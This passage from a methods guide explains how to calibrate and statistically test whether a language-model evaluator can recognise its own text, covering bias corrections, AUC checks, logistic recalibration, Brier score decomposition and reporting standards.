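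A diluted version of this control tests sensitivity. Suppose researchers add true author labels to a random fifth of 200 matched pairs. If the evaluator follows the labels and is at chance on the other pairs, it will identify its own text correctly in about 60% of all pairs. A test of this size should detect that effect about four times in five. If repeated runs with different pairs labelled keep failing to detect it, a result of "no signal" from the unlabelled texts is only weak evidence that the evaluator can't recognise its own text.

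### Correcting for the prompt with neutral text

Zhao and colleagues introduced neutral text as a way to measure the bias of a prompt. They showed GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one positive and one negative, and then "N/A" as the third. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the neutral text, which in this example is the same as subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of "Positive". In practice, they averaged three neutral inputs, including an empty one. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

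Zhao and colleagues also give an example of how much a bias can lower accuracy. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 called far too many sentences positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.68 would have raised its accuracy to 94%.

Neutral text is hard to find. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied a task where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question were "N/A", the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question, probably because the two strings matched. Random words also gave a biased reading.

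"N/A" is also a poor choice for an individual authorship test, because it doesn't look like a news summary and an evaluator has good reason to give it a low score. Suppose the evaluator gives "N/A" a confidence of 0.02 and every real summary 0.50. The correction would add 3.89 to the log-odds of every summary, raising each score to 0.98 and making it look as if the evaluator recognised them all as its own.

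A better neutral input for a pairwise test is the same summary in both positions. Neither copy can be more likely to be the evaluator's own, so any preference for "1" must come from the digit or the position. Repeating the test with many summaries would show whether the preference is stable.

For the individual test, Zhou and colleagues' solution is more suitable. They average the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtract that average from each score. This assumes that an unbiased model's scores would balance out over the batch, which is reasonable when half the texts are the model's own. If only a tenth were its own, the correction would push far too many texts above 0.5.

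### Correcting for the answer options

Zheng and colleagues developed a similar correction for multiple-choice questions, where they found a large bias. Moving every correct answer to option A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to option D lowered it to 41.2%.

One method estimates the bias by rotating the options on a small sample of questions and averaging the log probabilities for each letter. With two texts, this means averaging the log-odds of "1" over both orders, which cancels the effect of the texts and leaves the bias. The method then subtracts this bias from the log-odds for the remaining questions, which need only one order each. In experiments, a sample of about 5% of the questions was enough.

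### How reliable the corrections are

Recent tests suggest that calibrating with the average score on real inputs works better than calibrating with neutral text. Guo and Yuan examined 45 cases in which a model gave nearly the same label to everything. Neutral text repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the batch average restored the balance between the two labels in all 45, but accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the sentences once the bias was gone. Bringing an evaluator's average score to 0.5 therefore does not show that it can distinguish one text from another.

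Bhatt and Ivanova compared three calibration methods: neutral text, the batch average and their own method, which averages over a small set of questions with equal numbers of each right answer. On yes/no questions, calibrating with neutral text improved the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 8B models in seven of eight comparisons. On questions with four options, it lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points. Their own method worked best on most of the yes/no tasks, and on reading questions it raised the base model's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. About 100 questions were generally enough for a stable correction.

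Whether a correction can be reused is less clear. Zheng and colleagues found that theirs carried over reasonably well from one subject to another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Bhatt and Ivanova set a stricter standard, under which a reused correction had to keep at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of their corrections met this standard on a new dataset, and 10% with a new model or prompt. Estimating the bias again for each evaluator, prompt and collection is therefore safest.

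### Checking discrimination first

The first statistic to calculate is the AUC, separately for each rival author, from unrounded confidences. Subtracting a constant from all the log-odds can't change the AUC, so it can be calculated before the corrections above. If the evaluator answered several versions of the question, the AUC should be calculated from its average log-odds for each text.

If the whole 90% interval for the AUC lies within the margin around 0.5 chosen in advance, the analysis can stop, since no increasing rescaling of the scores can create discrimination. If the interval extends beyond the margin but still includes 0.5, the result is inconclusive and the test needs more sources. If the AUC is reliably below 0.5, the reversal needs an explanation rather than a rescaling.

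Recalibration is worthwhile only if the AUC is reliably above 0.5. Even then, recalibration can't show why the evaluator ranks its own texts higher. An evaluator that responds to quality or length can be perfectly calibrated on one collection of texts and poorly calibrated on the next.

### Fitting a bias and a slope

Two numbers are enough to correct most shifted or squeezed scores. If $x$ is the raw confidence and $\hat{x}$ the calibrated one, the correction is

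$$\ln\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}} = a + s\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The intercept $a$ corrects bias, and the slope $s$ corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. Scores that are already calibrated have $a = 0$ and $s = 1$. An intercept of 4 with a slope of 1 turns a raw score of 0.12 into 0.88, which means that the evaluator is heavily biased towards "no". A slope of 20 with an intercept of 0 turns 0.525 into 0.88, which means that the evaluator is very underconfident. Overconfident scores need a slope between 0 and 1.

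The fit is an ordinary logistic regression, which finds the intercept and slope that give the true authors the highest probability. Researchers should fit it on one set of sources and test it on another, keeping all the texts from a source in the same set. Otherwise the regression can fit the quirks of particular articles and look better than it is.

A slope near zero can mean either that the model is overconfident or that its scores are unrelated to authorship, which is another reason to check the AUC first. If every text the model wrote scores higher than every text it didn't write, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the software will either fail or return an arbitrary large number. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on large slopes.

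Chat models are usually overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident on exam questions, whatever data the training used. If the same pattern holds here, a chat model should need a slope below 1. Scores that cluster tightly around 0.5 but contain a real signal would need a slope far above 1, so such a result should be checked carefully on new texts. However, confidence about authorship may behave differently from confidence in an exam answer.

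### A worked example near 0.5

The invented evaluator with a faint signal gives its own texts an average of 0.503 and others 0.497, both with a standard deviation of 0.003. If both sets of scores follow normal curves and half the texts are its own, the calibrated log-odds are the gap between the averages, divided by the variance and multiplied by the distance from the midpoint:

$$\frac{0.503 - 0.497}{0.003^2}\,(x - 0.5) \approx 667\,(x - 0.5)$$

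After calibration, a score of 0.503 becomes a confidence of 0.88 (log-odds of 2), and a score of 0.497 becomes 0.12 (log-odds of −2). Near 0.5, the raw log-odds of a score $x$ are about $4(x - 0.5)$, so the slope in the regression would be about 167.

Such a steep slope also magnifies errors. With 50 texts of each kind, the standard error of the slope would be about a fifth of its value. From that uncertainty alone, a score of 0.503 could be calibrated to anything from about 0.78 to 0.94. With 500 of each, the range would be about 0.85 to 0.90.

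Some services make this correction impossible. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Its interface rounded them to two decimal places, so both 0.503 and 0.497 would come back as 0.50. When the researchers ran the same questions four times, Jev returned identical probabilities every time for only 19% to 87% of them, depending on the dataset.

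### What the Brier score can separate

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidences, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. To separate them, group the texts by confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of texts in group $k$, $x_k$ their confidence, $o_k$ the share of them that the evaluator wrote, and $\pi$ the share it wrote overall. Then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (x_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

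Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the overall share, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of texts and is 0.25 when the evaluator wrote half of them.

| Evaluator | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
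| 0 or 1 at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Faint signal, raw scores | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.25 | 0.247 |
| Faint signal, recalibrated | 0 | 0.138 | 0.25 | 0.112 |

An evaluator that gives every text a score of 0.5 puts all the texts in one group. On a balanced test its calibration error is zero. Its resolution is also zero, because the share of the model's own texts in that group is the same as the share in the whole test.

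Before recalibration, the evaluator with a faint signal has almost the same Brier score, 0.247, because its large calibration error nearly cancels its resolution. Recalibration removes the error and leaves the resolution unchanged, which lowers the score to 0.112.

As with calibration error, one wide group around 0.5 would hide the faint signal. Groups with equal numbers of texts avoid this.

### Changing the share of own texts

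A calibrated confidence applies only to the mix of texts behind it. If the share of own texts changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the new log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{\hat{x}'}{1-\hat{x}'} = \ln\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the evaluator wrote 10% of the texts instead of 50%, the log-odds that it wrote a given text fall by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A confidence of 0.12 becomes 0.015, and 0.88 becomes 0.45, which means the text is slightly more likely to be someone else's.

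The formula assumes that only the shares have changed. If the new collection also contains different authors, longer texts or another kind of writing, researchers need to fit the intercept and slope again. The prompt should still say "half" when researchers use this formula, because changing the stated share as well would count the change twice. Changing the stated share can also move a model's answers by much more or much less than the formula requires.

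In practice, the new share may be unknown. Iqbal and colleagues tested a method that estimates it from unlabelled texts. The method adjusts the confidences to the current estimate of the shares, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats. It reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, with no significant effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much further, so even a small labelled sample from the new collection is worth having.

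### From the observed pattern to the next check

| Observed pattern | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Own and other scores overlap at 0.5, AUC within the margin, easy comparison passed | The answers carry no useful signal | Train a classifier on the texts and examine the model's activations |
| Own and other scores overlap at 0.5, easy comparison failed | The test isn't working | Inspect the answer tokens, their total probability and the wording of the question |
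| Scores cluster at 0.5, AUC reliably above 0.5 | Underconfidence | Fit the slope and test it on new sources |
| Nearly every answer is "no", AUC reliably above 0.5 | Response bias | Fit the intercept and ask the opposite question |
| The average over both orders is 0.5, but each order gives a score near 0 or 1 | Position or digit bias | Average the log-odds and show the same text in both places |
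| Normalised scores are near 0.5, raw confidences near 1 | Compression from dividing by the sum | Compare the raw log-odds |
| Pooled result is 0.5, but some rivals give high scores and others low ones | The evaluator may be responding to quality or length | Replace its own text with an equally good one by another author |
| AUC reliably below 0.5 | The evaluator links a real difference to the wrong author | Add labelled examples to the prompt and retest |
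| The interval for the AUC includes 0.5 but extends beyond the margin | Undecided | Add more sources |

A study that reports a score near 0.5 should give readers at least the following:

- the full prompt, the share of own texts it states and the true share
- the tokens that counted as answers, their total probability and the precision of the saved scores
- the number of sources, and how the researchers matched the texts for length and topic
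- separate plots of the scores for own texts and for each rival's texts, before any averaging or division
- the AUC or paired win rate against each rival, with an interval that treats texts from one source as a group, and the margin chosen beforehand
- the results of the controls, including the comparison that the evaluator should pass
- any intercept and slope, the data used to fit them, and the Brier score on new sources before and after the correction
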